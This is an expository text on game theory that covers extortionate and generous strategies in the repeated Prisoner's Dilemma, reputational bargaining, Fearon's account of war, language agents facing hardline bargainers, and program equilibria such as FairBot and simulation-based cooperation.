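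Bob can also be the one who keeps his strategy fixed. If he plays tit-for-tat, he cooperates as often as Ann does, while she cooperates only 60% as often as he does. Both can be true only if neither cooperates, so they end up defecting forever, and Ann gains nothing from extortion. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies a class of "unbending" strategies against which extortion backfires, including many well-known ones. If an extortioner adapts to a fixed opponent of this kind, her best extortion factor is 1, a fair split. According to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), a strategy produced by machine learning is also unbending, and its presence made cooperation in a simulated population more resilient.

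Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about zero-determinant strategies negotiate an agreement in which each sets the other's score at the level of mutual cooperation. Neither can then gain by defecting, because neither controls their own score. The agreement seems a little fragile, since neither player loses anything directly by neglecting their side of it, and only the fear of retaliation holds them to it.

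### When extortioners meet each other

The paper's title described strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and the paper attracted a good deal of excitement. By July, Shulman (2012) had complained in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* about hype and misinterpretation, though he thought the paper itself was amazing. Biologists objected that "evolutionary" ordinarily refers to a population, where a strategy that spreads increasingly meets copies of itself.

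Extortioners do badly against copies of themselves. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so they get stuck there and earn 0 each, while someone who always cooperated with them would earn 0.8. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that a similar problem affects strategies that fix an opponent's score. Using Press and Dyson's payoffs, the paper tests one of these against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The score-fixer wins every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each when they meet, while score-fixers earn only 2 each against their own kind, so the score-fixers die out.

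A score-fixer that recognized other score-fixers could cooperate with them and exploit everyone else. In Adami and Hintze's calculation, such a strategy takes over a population of unconditional defectors if it makes up more than 20% of the population at the start. If the opponents also learn to recognize each other and cooperate among themselves, it needs more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived, because the victims can evolve to imitate the signal that score-fixers use to recognize each other, or learn to detect it.

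Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a different group of zero-determinant strategies, the generous ones, does well in populations. Their baseline for both players' scores is the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. For instance, if Ann cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, she defects eight times for every ten times Bob does. Both get 2 when he always cooperates, but when he always defects, he gets 0.6 and she gets −0.2. She never finishes ahead of him, but he can't do better than cooperate, and two players like her earn 2 each.

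In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, which use the same payoffs as here, populations of 100 that began with extortion moved to generosity and stayed there. But Ann can be too forgiving. In a population of that size, selection favours a replacement for her strategy unless an opponent who departs from mutual cooperation loses at least about 51% as much as she does. In the example, he loses 64% as much. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every memory-one strategy, the population spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

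Generosity doesn't always work well. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well in every setting, so a player still needs some idea of who the opponents are.

### People facing an extortioner

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They didn't tell the students whether the opponent was a person or how long the game would last. Some programs were extortionate, the strongest with an extortion factor of 3, and others were generous. Against either kind, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

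The extortioners earned more than their opponents, as the theorem requires, but less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round and the strongly generous one 23.7. Students cooperated only 34.2% of the time with extortioners, compared with 67.7% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of them refused to cooperate with an extortioner at all. Against the strong extortioner, a drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation rate cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

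Hilbe and colleagues think that a wish for fairness explains much of this, and more than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions. But students who thought they were playing another student also had a selfish reason to resist, because a person might give in. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for participants to learn what the program rewarded.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, varied the length of the game and what people knew about the opponent. Their 256 students played 60 or 500 rounds against the strong extortioner or the strong generous program, and only some of them learned that they were facing a computer. The extortioner outscored the generous program only when students knew this and played 500 rounds. In that condition, the extortioner averaged 2.94 a round and the generous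 program 2.26, and students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

This is close to what Press and Dyson predicted for an opponent who has fixed a strategy and no longer adjusts it. It is also partly due to the weakness of the generous program, which some students kept exploiting even though this lowered their own payoffs. Telling people that they face a computer also changes two beliefs at once, because they may expect a program not to yield and may also mind less if it treats them unfairly. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond in the same way to a person they knew was following a fixed strategy.

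People who try extortion themselves have mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that their subjects tried to get the larger share but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of some Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. In the 2019 study of competitive rewards, extortion between people was profitable only when the experimenters added a bonus for the higher earner.

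### What a player learns from a theorem

The 2012 paper didn't change the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the standard models of knowledge, Ann would have learned nothing from it. A player in these models knows whatever is true in every situation they consider possible, and a theorem about the game is true in all of them. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Anyone who had it and knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

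Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern weakened the assumption in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). In their model, a player explicitly believes something that follows from their beliefs only if they are aware of the matter it concerns. A theorem can then change what a player does by adding to their explicit beliefs, even though it doesn't rule out any state of the world.

Halpern and Leandro Rêgo applied awareness to games in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2006). The usual theory has one game that everybody knows. They instead use a collection that includes the actual game, the game as each player sees it at each point, the game as that player thinks the others see it, and so on. In equilibrium, each player does best in the game they believe they are playing. Ann may therefore do something only because she thinks Bob has overlooked a move. A player can also suspect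 that the opponent has moves the player can't name, as a general might before a war.

In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), Burkhard Schipper observes that playing such an equilibrium can end it. If Ann uses a move that Bob hadn't thought of, he will know about it the next time they play. Schipper models a series of games, each including what the players discovered in the last. He proves that sensible play can always lead to a game in which they discover nothing more and their beliefs fit what they see.

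Zero-determinant strategies fit these models only in part. Bob knew all along that Ann could cooperate or defect, and anyone could have written down 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, but players didn't know what effect using those numbers would have. When Ann uses them, Bob sees only familiar moves and has to work out her rule from them. Akin points out that a long game gives each player enough data to estimate the other's strategy. Hilbe and colleagues remark that an extortioner looks like a conditional cooperator with a slight bias, which may be one reason theorists took so long to notice that extortion was possible.

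Some theorists had already noticed part of it. *Equal Pay for All Prisoners* (1997), by Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, described strategies that fix an opponent's score. Even so, Press and Dyson wrote that they knew of no earlier work, and Adami and Hintze say that the discovery surprised the field. So for most players, when the result was proved mattered less than when they and their opponents heard of it.

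### Advice that everyone has read

Once a result is widely known, it may no longer be good advice for a player. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, saw this as a basic difference between economics and the natural sciences. In a passage quoted in *Theory Absorption and the Testability of Economic Theory* (Dacey, 1976), he assumes that nature is unaffected by our theories about it, whereas an economic theory that people know affects the economy it describes. The term theory absorption comes from *Competition and collusion in bilateral markets* (Morgenstern and Schwödiauer, 1976). Morone, Sandri and Uske (2006) explain it as the problem of whether a theory "can survive its own acceptance".

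A Nash equilibrium passes this test by definition. The advice to be generous also passes, because two players who follow it get 2 each and neither could get more by switching to any other strategy. The advice to extort fails, because two players who follow it get 0 each.

Advice can pass the test and still not help the first person who reads it. In the guessing game, the advice to choose 0 passes but usually loses. The number that would have won Nagel's experiment, 24.5, fails because the winning number would have been 16.3 if everyone had chosen it. Morone and colleagues note that theorists have hardly discussed whether people with limited reasoning can grasp an equilibrium. They study the question with guessing games in which none, some or all of the players learn how to derive it. People may also reach an equilibrium without theory. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*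 says that experienced players tend to learn to play an equilibrium, while players in an unfamiliar game would have to find it by reasoning.

Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon separated a player's own knowledge from the player's beliefs about the opponent in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002). Two players bargained over $5, and the first player made an offer. If the second rejected it, the sum fell to $2.50 and the second made an offer. If the first rejected that, the sum fell to $1.25 and the first offered again. If the second rejected the last offer, both got nothing. Backward induction starts from the last round, where the first player could claim nearly all of the $1.25. The second would therefore have to offer that much in the middle round, keeping $1.25. So the first player should offer about $1.25 at the start and keep $3.75.

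Subjects offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to robots that they knew would play by backward induction, and $1.22 to the same robots after being taught the method. Offers therefore fell by 27 cents when the opponent was a robot, and by another 62 cents after the lesson. The researchers hid the amounts behind boxes on a screen to see what people looked at. Even when they faced a robot, untaught subjects didn't look at the later rounds in the order, or for as long, as backward induction requires. Before the lesson, they didn't make the calculation, although they had all the facts and an opponent who would play the equilibrium.

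The lesson was valuable because the robots already played that way. A taught player who offered $1.22 to an untaught person would risk a rejection, since people often turn down small shares, so it would be sensible to offer more than the theory recommends. Extortion, by contrast, benefits Ann most when she alone knows the theorem and Bob simply adjusts his play to raise his own score. If he learns of the theorem and she knows that he has, she has to worry about whether he will refuse to give in.

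## Bargaining with an opponent who may never give way

In the bargaining game that Eric Johnson and his colleagues used, the third offer was the last, so a player could work backward from it. Real negotiations often have no last offer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the game without one. Ann and Bob have to divide a pie of size 1. Ann proposes a division, and Bob either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They take turns until somebody accepts. Suppose that each round of delay lowers the value of the pie by 10% for both of them, and that all of this is common knowledge.

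Almost any division can result from a Nash equilibrium. If Ann will insist on 90% forever, Bob does best to take 10%. But he has no reason to believe that she would insist. If each day's delay reduces the value of a share by a tenth, she would do better to accept an offer of 85% today than to wait for 90% tomorrow, which would be worth only 81% to her now. Rubinstein therefore requires each player's strategy to be a best response after every possible sequence of offers.

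This requirement leaves only one division. Let M be the largest share that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium, and m the smallest. The player who responds today will propose tomorrow, so they reject anything below 0.9m and accept anything above 0.9M. So M is at most 1 − 0.9m, and m is at least 1 − 0.9M. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives M − m ≤ 0.9(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal. The proposer's share x then satisfies x = 1 − 0.9x, so Ann keeps 52.6% and offers Bob 47.4%, which he accepts immediately.

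Impatience weakens a player. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Roldán 2017) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of the pie's value that the first proposer and the other player keep after a one-round delay. If Ann proposes first and loses 5% per round while Bob loses 10%, she gets 69%. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round and Ann loses less, Rubinstein shows that she gets the whole pie.

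None of these negotiations ever lasts beyond the first offer, although real strikes and lawsuits can go on for months.

### When either side may be stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, explain delay by assuming a small chance that a player is a stubborn type, who always demands the same share and rejects anything less. All other players are flexible but can pretend to be stubborn.

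Suppose first that only Bob might be stubborn, and that the stubborn type would demand 60%. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that if the players can make offers quickly enough, Ann gives Bob his 60% almost at once, however unlikely he is to be stubborn. She would resist only if she expected him to give way soon. Each refusal makes her more confident that he won't, so there must be a last moment when resisting makes sense. Shortly before that moment, a flexible Bob would hold out because Ann is about to concede. She therefore gains nothing by resisting that long, and the last moment must come earlier. The same argument then applies to that earlier moment, and so on back to the start of the bargaining.

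When both players might be stubborn, this result means that showing any flexibility amounts to conceding. If Ann makes an offer that a stubborn Ann would never make, Bob learns that she is flexible while she still thinks he might be stubborn, so he soon gets what he demanded. Each player therefore only has to decide how long to hold out.

Let a₁ and a₂ be Ann's and Bob's demands, which add up to more than 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which they discount the future. If Ann concedes, she gets 1 − a₂. Waiting for a short time t costs her r₁(1 − a₂)t. If Bob concedes at rate λ₂, there is a chance of λ₂t that he does so in that time, and she then gets a₁ instead of 1 − a₂, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. In equilibrium, she must be indifferent between conceding and waiting a little longer, so the cost equals the expected gain:

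λ₂ = r₁(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Bob has to concede at a rate just high enough to keep Ann waiting, so his rate depends on how impatient she is. Ann's rate depends on Bob's impatience for the same reason.

If both players demand 60% of the pie and discount at 10% a month, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a month. Suppose each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn. The probability that a player is still holding out falls to 1% after 23 months, when only stubborn players are left. A flexible player does equally well by conceding at any time before then, including at the start, so each expects 40% of the pie. Together they lose about a fifth of it to delay.

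Now suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob is stubborn, while he still thinks there is a 1% chance that she is. If both conceded at a rate of 0.2 a month from the start, a flexible Bob would be sure to have conceded by month 15, but a flexible Ann might not have. If Bob were still holding out then, she would know he was stubborn and concede immediately. A flexible Bob who foresaw this would stop conceding shortly before month 15 and wait for her to concede, so these rates can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn.

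Ann therefore has to concede at the very start with probability 0.8. If she doesn't concede, the chance that she is stubborn rises from 1% to 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%, the same as Bob's. Bob expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and a flexible Ann still expects 0.40.

| Chance that Ann is stubborn | Chance that Bob is stubborn | Chance that Ann concedes at once | A flexible Ann expects | A flexible Bob expects |
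|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 5% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Bob gains 0.16 when Ann's suspicion that he will never give way rises from 1% to 5%, so he has good reason to encourage it. Ann has the same incentive, and if she makes Bob equally suspicious of her, each gets 0.40 again. A rare type also mattered in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because selfish players imitated it, but that type was a cooperator, and both players gained.

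The last row of the table is strange, because the players waste just as much when stubbornness is extremely rare. Abreu and Gul show that this depends on the players being exactly alike. If Bob demands 70% and Ann still demands 60%, Ann would get only 30% by conceding, so a smaller chance of Bob giving way is enough to keep her waiting. He concedes at a rate of 0.1 a month and she at 0.133, and he has to make up for his slower rate by sometimes conceding at the start. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, Bob concedes at once with probability 68%. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the probability is 90%, and it approaches 100% as stubbornness becomes rarer, so in the limit the greedier player gives way immediately and there is no delay.

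Flexible players have a reason to imitate a moderate type if there are many stubborn types to choose from. As stubborn players become rare, the players' shares approach the inverse ratio of their discount rates, so if Ann discounts at 5% and Bob at 10%, Ann gets about two-thirds of the total. In Rubinstein's model, the shares also depend on how long each player takes to reply to an offer, even if both reply very quickly. Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on these reply times, as long as both players can make offers often.

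The possibility of stubborn types, who never change their demands, can even shorten a negotiation. In *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, one player doesn't know how patient the other is. If there is also a chance of stubborn types, bargaining usually ends almost at once, and the uninformed player gets almost exactly what she would have got if she had known her opponent was the more patient type.

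### Optimism, second-order doubt and surprising offers

The best-known explanation for a failed negotiation is that both sides expected too much. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Muhamet Yildiz (2003) studies players who disagree about their future bargaining power. In each round, a player picked at random makes the offer, and each player may overestimate their own chance of being picked. Both know they disagree, so they don't share a common prior.

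Suppose two players are dividing a dollar that is worth 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow and nothing afterwards, and each is certain that he will be the one to make tomorrow's offer. Tomorrow's proposer can take everything, because the other player would get nothing by refusing. Each therefore wants at least 0.7 today. They can't both have it, so they wait. Economists have used two-period models like this to explain why people go to trial when a settlement would be cheaper.

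With four periods instead of two, the same optimism leads to immediate agreement. Suppose the dollar loses 30% of its value each day, and each player is always certain of making all the remaining offers. On the third day they disagree, as before, because each expects the whole dollar on the fourth. On the second day, each knows that refusing means a two-day wait for the dollar, which is then worth only 0.49 to them. The proposer can therefore offer 0.49 and keep 0.51. On the first day, each expects to be that proposer, but 0.51 tomorrow is worth only 0.357 today. The two claims total 0.714, which is less than the dollar, so they agree immediately.

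Yildiz proves that players agree immediately whenever it is common knowledge that they will stay optimistic for long enough. The prospect of future disagreement leaves less to gain from making a later offer, so players have less to be optimistic about. His theorem assumes that the players don't revise their beliefs much during the negotiation and that they are optimistic about their shares in an agreement, not about what they could get elsewhere. In a later review, *Bargaining with Optimism* (2011), Yildiz writes that optimistic players do wait when a deadline is near or when they expect events to change the other side's mind.

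*Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) shows that a player's beliefs about what another player knows can delay agreement. In its model, a seller names a price for an item that is worthless to him, and if the buyer refuses, he names another. The item is worth either 4 or 10 to the buyer, who knows which. If the seller's uncertainty about this value is the only uncertainty, and he can change his price quickly, they trade almost at once at a price near 4. A buyer with the high value refuses high prices because she knows that the price will soon fall.

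Suppose this buyer isn't sure whether the seller already knows her value. She thinks he is equally likely to know that it is 10 or to be uninformed, in which case he thinks 4 and 10 are equally likely. If there were no delay, an informed seller could quickly get about 10. An uninformed seller could copy him, get nearly 10 from a high-value buyer, and soon lower the price to 4 for anyone who still refused. He would expect about 7, which is the item's whole average value, leaving nothing for the buyer. But a high-value buyer could also refuse for a short time and get a price near 4 from an uninformed seller, which is worth at least 3 to her on average. The seller and buyer can't both get this much, so there must be a delay long enough for the buyer to find out whether the seller is bluffing.

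The delay disappears if every possible seller has some doubt about the buyer's value. Even a seller who is 99% sure that her value is 10 soon lowers his price when she refuses, and if she expects this, she won't pay much more than 4 at the start. This difference between 99% and 100% arises in the limit as the time between offers approaches zero. If offers are a week apart, a nearly certain seller could still keep his price high for a while. Feinberg and Skrzypacz have to restrict what the buyer may conclude from an unexpected offer. Without such a restriction, some equilibria have no delay, and in these any high price convinces her that the seller is uninformed.

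In *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, Amanda Friedenberg (2019) removes all uncertainty about payoffs. Her players correctly predict how the negotiation will go and are uncertain only about what would follow a surprising move. They satisfy Battigalli and Siniscalchi's condition of strong belief in each other's rationality. They may still agree late, because a player may hold back a good offer for fear that it would make the other more optimistic about what comes next. Friedenberg calls this second-order optimism.

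Suppose that Ann and Bob both expect to split the pie equally in the second round, which is worth 0.45 to each of them today. An equal split today would give each 0.5. But if such an early offer surprised Bob, he might conclude that Ann would accept 0.4 of the pie tomorrow. He would then expect to get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 by waiting, so he would reject her offer. If Ann thinks he would react this way, she makes an offer that he is sure to refuse and settles tomorrow. The delay comes from Ann's belief about how an early offer would change Bob's expectations, even though neither of them is too optimistic about the talks as they stand.

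Friedenberg points out in the supplement to her paper that parties who have dealt with each other for years can often learn each other's preferences, which makes private information a poor explanation when their talks fail. They may still learn little about each other's relevant responses to offers, because those responses follow moves that nobody makes.

### Fearon's explanations of war

A failed negotiation can lead to war instead of delay. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders would fight when they could agree on a similar outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. Suppose Ann and Bob lead countries that dispute a territory worth 1. Ann would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. She expects 0.5 from a war and he expects 0.3, so both would prefer any deal that gives her between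 0.5 and 0.7.

One of Fearon's answers is that leaders have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose that Bob doesn't know whether war would cost Ann 0.1, which makes her strong, or 0.4, which makes her weak. A strong Ann would accept 0.5 and a weak one would accept 0.2. If Bob offers 0.5, he keeps 0.5 for certain. If he offers 0.2, he keeps 0.8 if she is weak and expects 0.3 from the war if she is strong. The low offer is better for him if he thinks she is more than 40% likely to be weak. A strong Ann would like to tell him so, but a weak Ann would tell him the same thing. Abreu and Gul's flexible players face a similar problem. They could both save time by admitting that they are flexible, but neither wants to admit it first.

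Fearon doesn't accept optimism alone as an explanation of war. He argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, one must know something that the other doesn't. This assumes a common prior, an assumption Yildiz drops. Leaders who overrate their own armies may well violate it, but Fearon set out to explain only wars between rational leaders.

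Fearon's other main explanation is that leaders can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for six years. A war would permanently settle who owns it and again reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Ann would win a war this year with probability 0.5, but from next year on with probability 0.9. Bob expects 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 = 2.9 from fighting now. If he waits, the most she can give him this year is 1. Next year she could expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.4 from a war, so she would leave him at most 0.6 of the remaining 5. He would therefore get at most 1.6 by waiting, so he attacks. Ann also expects only 2.9 from fighting now, so both would prefer a deal that gives each of them 3, but she can't commit to keeping it once she is stronger.

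The belief that leads to war here, that Ann would demand more next year, is correct, and giving the leaders more information about each other wouldn't help. Agents that can make binding commitments and check each other's could avoid this problem. (Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but he thinks they matter less because one side can usually compensate the other.)

### People and language agents facing hard bargainers

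In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory by placing computer players among human bargainers. The computers made a fixed demand and never gave way, so the experimenters controlled how common stubborn players were. Some people imitated the computers' demands, as the theory predicts. Others opened with a demand that was compatible with the computers' demand, which avoided a conflict from the start.

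The theory predicted the direction of people's behaviour better than the size of the effects. People made aggressive demands more often than it predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. They may have suspected that some of the other people were stubborn too, or they may have disliked accepting the smaller share, as many students did when they faced an extortioner. The theory counts anyone who refuses an unfair split, however much they lose by it, as a stubborn type, so the true share of stubborn players in the laboratory may have been higher than the share the experimenters introduced. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer think the theory is most useful where the source of stubborn behaviour is well established. Elsewhere it is hard to apply, because its predictions can depend on differences that few negotiators could detect. If both players have a 1% chance of being stubborn, Ann's probability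 of conceding at once is 0, but if Bob's chance is 5% instead, her probability is 80%.

Language agents can also adapt to a hard bargainer, though it isn't clear that detailed adaptation helps them. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered five agents on GLEE, a platform where language agents play economic games against each other. The agents combined fixed rules with decisions by Claude Sonnet 5. In 15 days, they played 298,357 games, about a third of which were bargaining games with alternating offers over a shared pot. The researchers used fixed rules to label the opponents' behaviour. In bargaining, the most common label was "competitive–hardline", which applied to 11% of the games and described opponents who stalled, hardened their position or made mostly unfavourable offers.

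Zhang and colleagues then tested two versions of their agents against an automated player that had already shown this behaviour. The "blind" version always followed the same strategy. The "aware" version chose among several strategies based on how the game was going, including how many offers the opponent had made and how rigid it had been. They scored each game from 0 to 100 by ranking the agent's payoff against other payoffs from the same role and settings.

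| Game | Aware version: games, average score | Blind version: games, average score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a shared pot | 17, 24.46 | 21, 21.94 | +2.52 (−13.11 to +18.61) |
| Trading an item | 50, 48.76 | 50, 46.86 | +1.90 (−8.38 to +12.23) |

These results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. The researchers ran 334 games of each kind, but few had a suitable opponent. They also ran a simulation with 18,000 test cases per game, in which both versions faced identical situations. The aware version chose a different strategy in 10.5% of the simulated bargaining cases, and its average score fell slightly, from 15.44 to 15.35. In the trading game, its average score rose from 28.45 to 28.68. The simulation gives much more precise results, but it relies on the researchers' own equations for how opponents respond.

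The comparison also tests only whether further detail about a hard bargainer's behaviour helps an agent. It can't show whether recognizing a hard bargainer helps, because both versions acted only after the system had identified one. In Abreu and Gul's theory, such detail has limited value, because a flexible player imitating a stubborn one makes the same demands and refusals until conceding. To decide how long to resist, an agent also needs to know what share of opponents are truly inflexible. On a platform full of automated players, many of which may follow fixed rules, that share could be far higher than 1%.

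## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

An automated player that follows fixed rules can show those rules to its opponent before they play. In a program game, Ann and Bob each submit a program that takes the other's code as input and then chooses an action. Here the underlying game is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so nobody can punish a defection later. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

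Defecting still gives Ann 1 more than cooperating against any fixed action of Bob's. But she now chooses a program rather than an action, and changing her program changes what Bob's program reads and perhaps what it does. If Bob's program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, she gets 2 by submitting one of those and at most 0 by submitting one that defects.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

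The simplest program of this kind compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later used it again, according to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. (The comparison is possible because programmers can write programs that reproduce their own text.)

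If Ann and Bob both submit this program, they get 2 each. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects, and she gets 0 or −1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to a folk theorem in 2004. Programs that check each other's text can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure against opponents trying to punish them. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one doesn't require patient players, because Bob's program reads Ann's before it acts and can punish her in the same round.

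But the programs have to match exactly. If Ann adds a comment to her code, which doesn't change what the program does, the two programs defect against each other. They also defect if she writes hers in Python and Bob writes his in C++. Each author could add a list of approved programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A program could instead work out what the other one will do. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues analysed this program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), though it goes back to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because any program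 can be encoded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and that both searches must fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

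The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that it can then prove P itself. Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. The argument by Barasz and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. If B has a proof, Ann's program finds it and cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A has a proof, B is true.
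2. From a proof of "A and B", one can derive A and B separately. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove them.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
5. Each program therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which means "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S proves P. So if S has a proof, P has one too, and by the theorem's assumption P is then true. This is what S means, so the system has now proved S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

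FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, such a proof exists, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the way FairBot works if neither search had found a proof.

FairBot as described isn't quite a computer program, because its search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k characters, plus an allowance for the length of the opponent's code, and proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two such programs cooperate with each other whenever both limits are large enough. They need not be identical or use the same limit, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.

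FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof fails, and without this axiom Peano arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails.

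### Cooperating after running the other program

Bob's program could also find out what Ann's will do by running it. If both programs always do this, Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on without end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this endless loop. It cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

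If Ann and Bob both submit this program, the chain of simulations ends with probability e at each step, so it is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so Ann's and Bob's programs both cooperate. If e is 5%, a chain has 20 runs on average.

We can work out how large e may be. Suppose that Ann submits some other program, which cooperates with Bob's with probability q. Bob's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. With the payoffs used here, Ann gains 3 whenever Bob's program cooperates and loses 1 whenever hers does, so she expects

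3(e + (1 − e)q) − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q.

Ann's expected payoff increases with q if e is below 2/3, so she does best if her program always cooperates, which gets her 2. If e is 5%, a program that always defects gets only 0.15. Ann can't write a program that cooperates when Bob's program runs it as a test and defects in the real game, because it gets the same input both times.

The limit of 2/3 matches that of the repeated game, where cooperation was worthwhile if another round followed with probability at least 1/3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that the chain of simulations is like a repeated game played inside the programs. Each program cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move, and e is the chance that the game stops after each round.

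FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program use very different methods, but Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that they all cooperate with one another. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the simulating program cooperates. Such a proof would therefore lead both programs to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept opponents that defect against defectors with high probability rather than always, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with an unconditional defector. The program that looks for an exact copy of itself still doesn't cooperate with any of the others.

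### More players and less trust in a single test

Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − e, each simulation starts almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when e is below 1/2, the chance that the process ever stops is at most e/(1 − e), or about 5% if e is 5%. In their solution, each program first picks a random number of earlier rounds to simulate. It then runs the others with random inputs that make them pick smaller numbers, so the simulations have to stop. The programs also need to store their results, because otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time is infinite when e is small.

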